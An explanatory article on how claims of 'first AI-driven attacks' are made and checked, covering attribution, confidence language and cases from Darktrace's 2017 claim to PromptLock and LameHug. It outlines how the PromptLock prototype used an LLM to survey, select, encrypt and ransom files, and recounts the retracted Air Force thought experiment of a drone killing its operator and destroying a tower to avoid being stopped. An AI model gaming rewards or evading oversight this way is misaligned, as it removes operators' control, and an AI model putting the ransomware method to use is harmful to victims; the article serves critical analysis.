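# How claims of first AI-driven attacks get made, contested and settled

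## What a claim of a first AI-driven attack says, and what would show it

A first claim is a public statement that an incident is the first known of its kind. Since 2017, security firms, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, victims and official bodies have made such claims about cyberattacks, describing AI as the attacker. Two prominent examples are Anthropic's November 2025 report of AI-run espionage and Google's report a year later of a fully automated attack. A first claim combines several statements, so a critic may dispute one while the claimant defends another.

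Most of the recent claims concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write prose, code and computer commands. An LLM by itself only produces text. An LLM connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, is called an agent, and it can take many steps towards a goal on its own. The software that runs the model's commands and feeds the results back to it is called the harness. Autonomy is how much of an operation the AI decides and does without a human, and a claim of autonomy means little unless it lists the steps it covers. "End to end" should mean from the first step of an attack to the last, but writers disagree about whether those steps include choosing the target and preparing the servers.

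Researchers also write attack programs, called proofs of concept, only to show that an attack is possible. Nobody has used such a program against a victim. An attack "in the wild" hits a real target, outside laboratories and tests.

### One headline, five claims

The invented headline "Copper Fox gang's AI breaks into Danish bank without human help, in world first" contains five claims: somebody broke into the bank, AI carried out the break-in, no human directed it, Copper Fox was responsible, and no such attack had happened before.

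The break-in is the easiest part of the claim to check, because the bank owns the machines and its records should contain traces of the intruder. But the claim of a break-in can be false even if the technology is exactly as described. A malicious program with the bank's name in it doesn't prove that anyone broke into the bank, because it may be only a proof of concept.

If a break-in is real, whether AI carried it out depends on the attacker's software, and the victim sees only that software's effects. Speed is poor evidence of AI because ordinary scripts are fast too. Much better evidence would be a record of the AI agent's session, or a malicious program that sends requests to an LLM while it runs. The term "AI attack" also covers different degrees of AI use, from a criminal who asks a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email to one who lets an agent choose every command.

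"Without human help" is harder to show because it requires evidence that something did not happen. A complete record of the session would include every instruction a person typed during it, but not the work of the week before, when someone rented the servers, bought a stolen password and picked the bank. If the gang's members did all that and then left the agent alone for six hours, the headline is true only of those six hours, not of the whole operation.

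The claim can name the wrong gang and still be right about everything else, if another group copied Copper Fox's tools or used its name. Similarly, only "world first" would be false if an insurer in another country suffered the same kind of attack last spring and told nobody.

Some parts of the claim depend on others. If there was no break-in, the rest of the claim is false, and if a person typed the commands, the attack can't be the first AI-driven one. But proving one part doesn't prove the parts that depend on it. A bank that publishes its logs has established that the break-in happened, but nothing about Copper Fox.

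### The evidence and who holds it

No single party normally has evidence for all five parts. The victim has the network logs, which record connections in and out, and knows what is missing or broken. It may publish a post-mortem, a written account of the incident, but it writes this knowing that customers, regulators and lawyers will read it. Security vendors, which sell protection and investigate intrusions, collect malware samples (copies of the malicious programs). They also see many clients at once, so they can notice when the same tools appear in two places.

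When an attacker uses an AI company's own service, the company holds the transcripts, which record what an agent wrote, reasoned and did in one run. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private machines keeps the only transcript. That attacker also knows how much a person did, which is what outsiders most want to know, but has little reason to be honest about it. An attacker who confesses could exaggerate the machine's part to impress people or to shift blame.

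The evidence that vendors publish for others to check is mostly indicators of compromise, technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) follows an earlier study in sorting them into three types. Atomic indicators are single items such as an internet address or an email address. Computed indicators are chiefly hashes, short signatures computed from a file that stay the same unless the file changes. Behavioural indicators are combinations of actions that may match a known adversary's habits. All three types help to establish that an intrusion happened and that two intrusions came from the same attacker. They are much weaker evidence of whether a machine carried out the attack, since an AI agent and a person can use the same server and run the same program.

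In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) separate the traditional question of who is behind an intrusion from the question of which model and harness are carrying it out. A defender who watches only the target sees requests arrive and commands run, but not the agent's conversation. In one real campaign they cite, Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could name both the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

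Their own method uses decoy services that require an agent to write something, such as a record of a proposed change, before it receives the credentials it wants. Models differ in wording and in what they include, so a classifier compares the text with samples from known models. Combined with the names that agents gave when the decoy asked for one, this comparison identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A separate test on four harnesses reached 92%. These results are strong, but the defender must set up the decoy beforehand, and the victim of an ordinary break-in hasn't done so. The method also assumes that a model was involved in the attack.

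Even a full transcript needs careful reading. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, examined what an investigator can conclude from an agent's saved records. A tool log can establish what the agent submitted, such as the account number in a transfer, and what came back, but the agent's accompanying explanation establishes only that the agent wrote it. The researchers took 64 cases from simulated banking tasks and asked two LLMs to work out, among other things, which earlier record the agent had cited for a value. In one condition they withheld the table linking the agent's citation labels to actual records, so in 28 cases the correct answer was that the evidence could not settle the point. One of the LLMs, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of those 28 cases, and the source it named was right in 22.

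Those 22 answers were correct guesses, and a claim of a first AI-driven attack can be a correct guess too. A company may be right about an attack without publishing any evidence that would let outsiders confirm it.

### Attribution by degrees

Attribution means identifying who or what carried out an attack. Rid and Buchanan, then at King's College London, argued that it is a matter of degree, not a puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. They described three levels of attribution. The tactical level concerns how the attack worked, the operational level what kind of operation and attacker it was, and the strategic level who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic. Forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but analysts have to work out a motive by forming hypotheses and testing them.

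Many of the clues are easy to fake. The security company CrowdStrike once attributed a campaign to attackers in Russia because most of the software's creation times fell within Russian working hours. Rid and Buchanan, who report the example, add that anyone can forge such patterns. Zeltser recounts in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* that Olympic Destroyer, the malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, carried a fake header imitating the Lazarus Group, and that early analysis pointed to North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky later reconstructed the deception, and a US indictment named six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

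The remedy is to use more kinds of sources. When intruders raided US government networks in the late 1990s, in a case called Moonlight Maze, investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human informants and overhead photographs of suspected buildings. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. However, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) argue in *Stateless Attribution*, a Microsoft-funded RAND study, that private investigators have reached high-confidence findings without secret intelligence, while governments that withhold their evidence face disbelief. Both points can be true, because a government can identify an attacker correctly without convincing others.

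An AI agent adds a step to attribution, because showing that a certain model issued the commands does not establish who set it going or who should answer for it. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes several types of attribution and notes that the last, to an "ultimately responsible party", involves law, policy and politics to a very large degree.

### What "high confidence" means

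In a threat intelligence report, a company describes attackers it has observed, often attaching a confidence level to its conclusions. The practice comes from US intelligence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, expressed in terms with set ranges, such as "likely" for 55 to 80% and "almost certain" for 95 to 99%. Confidence has no number and depends on the analyst's grounds for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

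Some vendors publish their own definitions of confidence levels. Sophos writes in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* that high confidence generally indicates consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps or assumptions and a low potential for deception. It adds that a high-confidence judgment is not a fact or a certainty and might be wrong.

The confidence scale is loosely defined. A National Intelligence University (2024) research note, written in 2019 and released by the government five years later, found that the original 2007 rules had never defined the levels. Most agencies agreed on high, moderate and low but disagreed on the criteria. All of them stressed the quality of sources, but only some weighed the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Outside government, Davis and colleagues found no universal confidence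 metric and no standard method. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that governments accusing one another in public gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

A vendor that writes "high confidence" in a report is rating its own evidence, on a scale that may be private. The rating applies only to the claim it is attached to. High confidence that Copper Fox was behind the break-in is not evidence that no human directed it.

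### Why "first" is hard to prove and easy to like

To prove that an attack was the first, one must show that no earlier case exists, including any that victims hid or nobody noticed. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, came to light in July 2010, but Rid and Buchanan report that later analysis traced versions of it back to November 2005. "First known" is more accurate, and the value of that claim depends on how thoroughly the speaker has searched for earlier cases.

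The other difficulty is that almost any incident can be called a first if the category is defined narrowly enough. Rid and Buchanan call Moonlight Maze the first large-scale state-on-state set of network intrusions in history. Davis and colleagues begin their history in 1986, when Cliff Stoll, a system administrator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, discovered intruders copying data and helped to track them down. The two accounts do not conflict, because "large-scale" and "state-on-state" exclude the earlier case. An incident can also be first without being important. Rid and Buchanan give the example of attackers who used hijacked data centres to flood American banks with traffic in 2012, which was technically new but had no wider strategic significance.

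Several groups benefit from calling an attack a first. Vendors can sell defences against a new threat that customers' existing products may not stop. An AI company can show what its models can do and how closely it watches them. Journalists get something new to report, and a victim would much rather have been breached by an unprecedented AI attack than through a server it had failed to patch. These interests justify asking for the evidence, but not assuming that there is none. Rid and Buchanan, for example, credit competition among security companies with producing the most detailed public attribution reports, and took almost all their own examples from those reports.

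### The Düsseldorf hospital, 2020

One well-known claim of a first did not involve AI and was corrected within two months of being announced. In September 2020, ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. According to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a summary by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), the attackers had probably hit the wrong target. Their ransom note was addressed to the affiliated university, and when police told them they had shut down a hospital, they handed over the decryption key and disappeared.

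The hospital had stopped admitting emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal instead, and she died. Prosecutors opened an inquiry into negligent homicide. Early accounts differ on how far she was taken. CCDCOE gives 32 kilometres, while DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) gives roughly 60.

The immediate headlines varied in caution. The New York Times reported "the first known death from a cyberattack", while Hackett (2020) was titled *Ransomware attack on a hospital may be first ever to cause a death*. In *Documented Death from a Ransomware Attack*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) thought this was the first documented case and compared it with the WannaCry attack of 2017, which diverted British patients but caused no documented deaths. The blogger flyingpenguin argued in *Ransomware “Officially” Kills a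 Person* that computer attacks had undoubtedly killed people before, and that the new part was somebody's willingness to say so on record.

The claim failed on causation. In November the journalist William Ralston reported in Wired UK that Markus Hartmann, Cologne's chief public prosecutor, had found the hackers not responsible for the death. *Fact check* (Pressman, 2020) quotes Hartmann: "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome." He said the woman's medical condition was the sole cause. That is a stronger conclusion than dropping a case for lack of proof, and stronger than CCDCOE's summary that she "likely would have died anyway".

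The prosecutor found that the attack lengthened the woman's journey before she died but did not kill her. Nobody had doubted that the attack happened, and the attackers' identity, still unknown, did not affect the finding. A claim that AI drove an attack can also fail on causation, if a model was used in the operation or wrote some of its code but a person carried it out.

The correction spread more slowly than the claim. Two days after Ralston's article, Microsoft cited the Düsseldorf death in a blog post on the dangers of cyberattacks. In June 2025, King's College Hospital, a London hospital trust, stated that a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests, had contributed to a patient's death through a long wait for a result. Claims Journal (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack "caused or contributed to a death".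 This category is narrower than the 2020 one because it requires official confirmation, but wider because the attack need only have contributed to the death.

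## Early claims, 2017 to 2023: a vendor, an insurer, a UN panel and the US Air Force

The Düsseldorf claim was discredited because a prosecutor investigated the death and made his conclusion public. Four claims from 2017 to 2023 did concern AI, but only one was resolved as clearly, when the officer who had made it retracted it.

### An attack in India, 2017

Darktrace sells software that learns what normal activity looks like on a customer's network and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Norton (2017) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Set to Compound Cyber Challenges*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, that the company had found a "never-before-seen attack" at a client in India. Nicole Eagan, Darktrace's chief executive, said the malware used "rudimentary machine learning" to study how people normally behaved on the network and then imitated them, which made it harder for security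 tools to notice.

Business Standard's *Hackers find ideal testing ground for attacks* had carried a more modest version of the claim four months earlier. In that article, Darktrace mentioned only "early indicators" of AI and said it had caught the malware before it did any damage. The reporter added that the program "stopped short of being a full-fledged AI-driven piece of software".

Darktrace declined to tell the Journal any more about the case. Neither article contains the client's name, a file hash or a server address, so no other company could look for the malware or analyze it. Only the code would show whether the malware learned anything, because a program with a few fixed rules, such as working only in office hours and connecting only through common ports, can also blend in and might look the same from the network.

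Three months after the Journal article, researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of how criminals and governments might misuse AI. They knew of "no publicly documented evidence" of AI-based attacks, and wrote that some popular accounts relied on circumstantial evidence to claim that attackers were already using AI. They also conceded that investigators might struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation, so the lack of documented cases didn't prove that there had been none.

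The best evidence against counting the Indian case as a first comes from Darktrace itself. In *The Next Paradigm Shift* (2018), the company's white paper on AI-driven attacks, its director of threat hunting, Max Heinemeyer, described three other intrusions from the previous twelve months and printed file hashes for two of them. He left out the Indian case, perhaps only because it was too old, but he also described AI attacks as something still to come. He predicted copycats "once the first successful AI-driven attacks hit organizations", which might leave room for an earlier attack that was caught early. But he also wrote of the time "when AI-driven malware becomes a reality", which leaves very little room for any earlier case.

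Criminals had been using machine learning for longer than that. Norton's own article describes Death by Captcha, a service that had for years used machine learning to read the distorted letters websites display to block automated programs.

### A cloned voice, 2019

The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reported that a caller had used AI software to imitate the voice of a German company's chief executive. In March 2019 the caller told the head of the company's British energy subsidiary to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent it. The account came from one company, the insurer Euler Hermes, which would not name either firm.

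The theft itself is credible, because Euler Hermes covered the whole loss and an insurer has every reason to check a claim before paying it. The evidence for a synthetic voice is much weaker. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech. Rüdiger Kirsch, the insurer's fraud expert, believed the criminals had used a commercial product, and when he tried one on his own voice, he thought the result sounded real. His test showed that the criminals could have carried out the fraud that way. But a good human mimic would have left the victim with the same memory, and spliced recordings, a method the Journal also described, might have done so too.

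The Journal's account doesn't mention a recording of the calls, which would have let specialists test the voice. Kirsch said the police inquiry had ended and investigators had identified no suspects. The Next Web (2019), retelling the story a few days later, attributed the missing names to an ongoing investigation. Europol, the European police agency, was not involved.

Several officials told the Journal that they had not heard of an earlier cybercrime in which the criminals had clearly used AI. But Philipp Amann, head of strategy at Europol's cybercrime centre, said it was unclear whether this was the first, because victims might not have reported other cases and police might not have noticed the technology. Packet Storm's *Forget email* rejected the claim because the security company Symantec had told the BBC that July about three similar frauds. The March fraud was therefore not the first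 known case, but it may still have been the first, since it may have happened before the other three.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The most famous early claim concerns the Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM that dives into its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In spring 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove General Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya covered the fighting in its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). By the end of May 2021, news sites were reporting that a robot might have hunted people down on its own for the first time.

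The headlines are based on two sentences in paragraph 63 of the United Nations report. In the first, the Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles (larger armed drones such as the Bayraktar TB-2) or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" like the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. Loitering munitions circle over an area until there is a target to hit. In the second sentence, the Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been set up to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

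The Panel evidently believed that the Kargu-2 had been in action, because it wrote in the next paragraph that retreating units suffered "continual harassment" from both kinds of weapon. The "or" in the first sentence means that, read strictly, it would be true even if the larger drones had done all the attacking, but that reading is probably too strict.

It is unclear whether any Kargu-2 chose its own target. A drone that doesn't need a data link may still have one, and its operator may still be using it. "Remotely engaged" suggests, if anything, a person at a distance. The two paragraphs do not describe any individual strike or give its date, its place or the number of drones involved. Press accounts put the attack in March 2020, presumably because the government announced its offensive on 27 March. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists 27 May as the date the Panel identified the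 Kargu-2 in Libya, and calls the drone a "loitering munition" without mentioning autonomy.

The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed or injured anyone either. In paragraph 64, "These suffered significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems, though it is easy to read as a reference to soldiers. The sentence before is about those systems, and the rest of the sentence is about using them "in a passive electro-optical role", which could not describe soldiers. James Vincent of The Verge, in one of the more careful articles on the case, still wrote that Haftar's forces had suffered the casualties. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) went further and cited the UN report for the claim that the Kargu-2 had contributed to casualties. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red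 Cross, reprints Vincent's article alongside the UN paragraphs.

Readers also cannot trace these sentences to particular sources, because a single footnote covers the Panel's whole account of how the fighting changed. It lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Turkey could have helped, but it was one of three countries that either did not answer the Panel's questions about arms shipments or gave no detail. The Panel also had little need to settle whether a person had been steering the drone. Its job was to establish who had broken the embargo, and a Turkish drone in Libya was a violation either way.

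### From "if" to "all on its own"

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons and terrorism, brought the passage to wider attention in May 2021 with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* The headline's answer was "Quite possibly". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of AI-based autonomous weapons being used to kill. This conditional wording leaves open whether the drones acted autonomously and whether anybody died.

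Some journalists reported both doubts. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had been killed, but that the experts had implied some probably were. The public radio station WRVO (2021) quoted Kallenborn's "if" and noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death, but the same story also said that a lethal autonomous weapon had "made its wartime debut".

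The technology site CNET dropped the doubt about whether the attack was autonomous. Its headline, preserved in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, presented the autonomous attack as a fact from the UN report. Slashdot's summary still treated the deaths as only possible. In the text Slashdot reproduced, CNET also misquoted the Panel by omitting the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" without marking the cut. This left the Kargu-2 and similar weapons as the only attackers.

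A headline that kept the word "may" could still mislead. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* continued "without being instructed to", but according to the Panel, the drones had been programmed to attack, which is a kind of instruction. News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* preserves a headline that ended "U.N. Says". According to the body of the same news report, kept in the AI Incident Database, the Panel's members were independent experts and the UN itself declined to comment.

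### The doubts, and why they don't settle it

Specialists objected within days. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, said the Panel had reported a "possible use" of such weapons. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told Vincent that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "But we don't necessarily know if it was." He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had been used in the same battle. Even with a list of the dead, it would be hard to tell which weapon had killed each person.

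*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raised a different objection, that more facts might not help much. It described the drones as "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons, either". They could probably pick out moving objects on video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but they probably couldn't rank objectives, adapt their tactics or apply the laws of war. The operators had also programmed them for the mission, which is itself a form of human control.

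Whether Libya could have been a first also depends on how "killer robot" is defined. Vincent's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition developed in the 1980s, which can wait over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any air defence radar it detects. If a killer robot is any weapon that finds its own target after launch, the Harpy was one decades before the Kargu-2, and a land mine arguably qualifies too. Kallenborn answered that the Harpy looks for radar signals, which a child walking down the street doesn't give off, whereas AI that works from a camera image might mistake the child for a soldier. That difference is a good reason to care about the Kargu-2, but it narrows the claim considerably, to the first attack on people by a weapon that used AI to recognise its targets.

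STM's own statements conflict. Its marketing, which Vincent quotes, advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against targets including people. After the UN report came out, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). A manufacturer has reason to advertise autonomy to buyers and to play it down once a UN panel has linked its product to an embargo violation. Both statements are about what the drone can do, which is weaker evidence than a record of how someone used it in Libya.

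Kallenborn accepted much of this. "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people", he told George Mason University, adding that it certainly could be and that verification would be difficult. But he argued that the lack of proof should not reassure anyone. Autonomy is a matter of programming, he told Vincent, and a Kargu-2 flying itself "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". If so, the first autonomous attack on people would leave the same kind of record as the Libyan case, with wreckage and survivors but no evidence of whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

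He is right about that, so the doubters cannot show that a human was in control. But a Kargu-2 controlled by a soldier would leave the same record, so the argument does not support the claim either. Kallenborn thought the Panel's wording "heavily implies" that the attack used machine learning. That is a fair reading of one paragraph, but the Panel showed no evidence for it that anyone else could examine.

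The question is still open. Rešlová writes that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed", and the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Kallenborn reduced the question to whether even one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. The operators would know, their Turkish advisers might, and the drone's stored settings might show it, but neither their accounts nor the settings are public.

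### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, published on the Society's website, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films.

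In Hamilton's story, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human approved or refused each strike. A refusal deprived it of points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower instead to prevent the operator from telling it to stop. Robinson and Bridgewater introduced this as "one simulated test", with good reason, since they quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation".

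The story spread fast, and several specialists disbelieved it at once. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who has written books on military AI, told DefenseScoop for *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* that systems trained by reward often do surprising things, but usually because they follow their instructions literally or find a flaw in the scoring. His favourite example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. A system that understood its controller's role and turned on that person would be a different kind of case. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought that Hamilton must have been describing a discussion exercise.

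The correction took days. The Air Force denied the story on Thursday evening, 1 June, and the Society published Hamilton's retraction the next day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said in a statement quoted in Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). According to the Society's notice, reproduced in PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, the idea came from outside the military and was "based on plausible scenarios and likely outcomes".

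The two explanations differed slightly. Stefanek thought that people had taken the colonel's remarks out of context, while Hamilton admitted that he "misspoke", as Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) also reported. Hamilton's explanation fits the quotation better. "We've never run that experiment," he said, but added that the Air Force didn't have to run it to see that a drone might plausibly behave that way.

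Nobody outside the Air Force inspected its simulations. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) said that it could not verify which ones the service or its partners had run, and that it didn't know where the thought experiment came from. Its verdict rested on the fact that Hamilton, whose word was the only evidence for the simulation, agreed with the denial. A military denial of an embarrassing story would have been weak evidence by itself. If Hamilton had stood by his account, the fact-checkers would have had two conflicting statements and no way to choose between them.

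In the three older cases, nobody could end the argument that way. The UN Panel was describing other people's operations, so even a retraction would not have revealed how the drones had flown. If Kirsch had changed his mind about the voice, that would not have shown what the callers had used. Darktrace could have published its malware sample or withdrawn the claim, but it did neither, and nobody could force it to.

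Hamilton's claim was also easier to settle because it failed on the first of the five parts of a claim, that the event happened. No simulation had taken place, so nobody had to work out what the drone had decided for itself. The other disputes were over how much a machine had done, and the people who knew were criminals, soldiers or a company that declined to discuss it.

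## PromptLock and the 80% figure: two claims about AI ransomware in 2025

Two claims about AI ransomware in 2025 were easier to check than those about the Kargu-2 and the cloned voice. One was about PromptLock, a program written by university researchers who soon identified themselves. The other was an 80% figure in a working paper, which readers could recalculate from the paper itself.

### A sample without a victim

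In late August, ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had discovered "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal rather than on a victim's computer. VirusTotal is a Google service that scans uploaded files for malware and lets security companies study them.

Ordinary ransomware carries its harmful code with it, but PromptLock carried prompts that it sent to gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had released for anyone to download earlier that month. The model generated short scripts, which PromptLock ran to list the files on the machine, inspect some of them, copy out a selection and encrypt it. According to The Hacker News (2025), PromptLock also had instructions for tailoring the ransom note to whether the victim's machine was a personal computer, a company server or a power distribution controller.

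ESET's researchers wrote that they had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress. A function for destroying data seemed unfinished. The researchers also published the hashes of seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows, which Darktrace had not done for the malware in its Indian case.

The publicity was less precise. ESET's press release of 27 August 2025 also called PromptLock a proof of concept, but its headline omitted the word "known", and its summary described ransomware "using GenAI to execute attacks". Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models". Even CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, which reported the program's real origin, said ESET had claimed to have discovered it "in the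 wild".

The program came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had found it without knowing where it came from. ESET knew only that the uploader was in the United States. On 3 September the company added a note to its article saying that academic researchers had contacted it and that their study's prototype "closely resembles" PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement. Both dates can be right if the company took a few more days to publish the note.

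The match is stronger than "closely resembles" suggests. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in the same programming language as PromptLock, using the same model to write the same kind of script for the same three types of machine. The researchers printed their prompts in an appendix, so anyone with a PromptLock sample could compare them with the prompts in it. They also tested a working function for destroying files, which ESET had thought was missing from PromptLock, so the uploaded samples may have been an earlier version.

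Raz and colleagues wrote in the study that "no usable ransomware samples were released", although they had uploaded the program to a site where security companies look for malware. The statement may still be true on a strict reading of "usable", because the program doesn't work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

### What the prototype could do

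The prototype used the LLM in four stages to survey the machine, pick out sensitive files, choose and carry out an attack on them (theft, encryption or destruction), and write a ransom note. When a task needed code, the model wrote a script, the program ran it, and the model checked the log to see whether it had worked. If it hadn't, the model tried again. No person stepped in during a run.

Raz and colleagues ran the prototype ten times each on a Windows personal computer, a company server running Linux, and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) standing in for an industrial controller. Each machine held between 200 and 500 files, including ten that the researchers had planted as sensitive. They tested gpt-oss-20b and a larger model from the same family, gpt-oss-120b.

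Both models could list nearly all the files, but they were much worse at recognising the sensitive ones. The smaller model found 63% of these overall and the larger one 69%. On the controller, where the planted files included firmware and settings, the scores fell to 38% and 48%. They were highest on the personal computer, at 78% and 83%, but the files there had names like "Family_SSN_List.csv" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv", and few people give sensitive files such descriptive names.

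The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its overview of results gives the larger model a 100% success rate at picking targets on the controller, and the accompanying text defines success as finding all ten planted files. A model that found 48% of them can't have met that definition. The 48% figure is safer to use because it comes from checking the model's choices against a known list.

Once the models had chosen their files, the smaller model successfully attacked 90% of them and the larger 96%. The larger model always wrote the cipher correctly, but the smaller one, which is the model in ESET's samples, did so in only one of the eight runs in which its encryption code worked at all. In most of the other seven, an attacker could have adjusted the decryption program to match the mistake. Raz and colleagues warn that such errors may occasionally make the files unrecoverable, which would harm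 the victim and eventually the criminal's business. The larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files, and that step succeeded in only 10 to 40% of its runs, depending on the machine.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The researchers estimated the cost at about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices.

The researchers called the attack "end-to-end" and "without human involvement", but every test began with the program already running on the victim's machine. The experiment did not cover breaking in, spreading to other computers, negotiating or collecting the money. People had also fixed the order of the four stages and the choice of three attacks. Within those limits, the model chose the files and wrote the code by itself, so the prototype carried out the middle of a ransomware attack autonomously.

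### First of what?

ESET kept its claim after learning who had written PromptLock. "Our findings remain valid", the company wrote in its note, because the samples were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". ESET was right that such a program existed and relied on an LLM while it ran. Many readers had also understood, falsely, that criminals had built it and were using it, though ESET had not written that. Raz told CyberScoop that the upload had been "a stroke of luck", and that presenting the program as in the wild "really made coverage widespread".

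News sites corrected the story in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its original article. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the program was not an attempt at criminal malware. SecurityWeek's article now opened by saying that AI-powered ransomware had arrived but that PromptLock wasn't it. A report from Anthropic that month gave the first claim some support. As CyberScoop noted, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which monitors AI incidents, classed PromptLock as a hazard because nobody had come to harm (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, 2025).

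By then, SecurityWeek and ESET agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware. Whether PromptLock was a first depends on a similar choice of words.

Six weeks before ESET's announcement, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, had described another program that used an LLM. Its advisory of 17 July, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), covered malware called LameHug. Attackers posing as ministry officials had sent emails from hijacked accounts to government bodies to deliver it. The Hacker News reported in July that the program contained descriptions of what the attackers wanted, which an LLM turned into commands. LameHug reached the model, Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

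CERT-UA blamed APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with medium confidence. It gave no reasons, according to *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a note by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. The attackers had sent LameHug to real targets weeks before ESET announced PromptLock. In early August, Resilience Media (2025) described LameHug as the first known LLM-powered malware used in active attacks.

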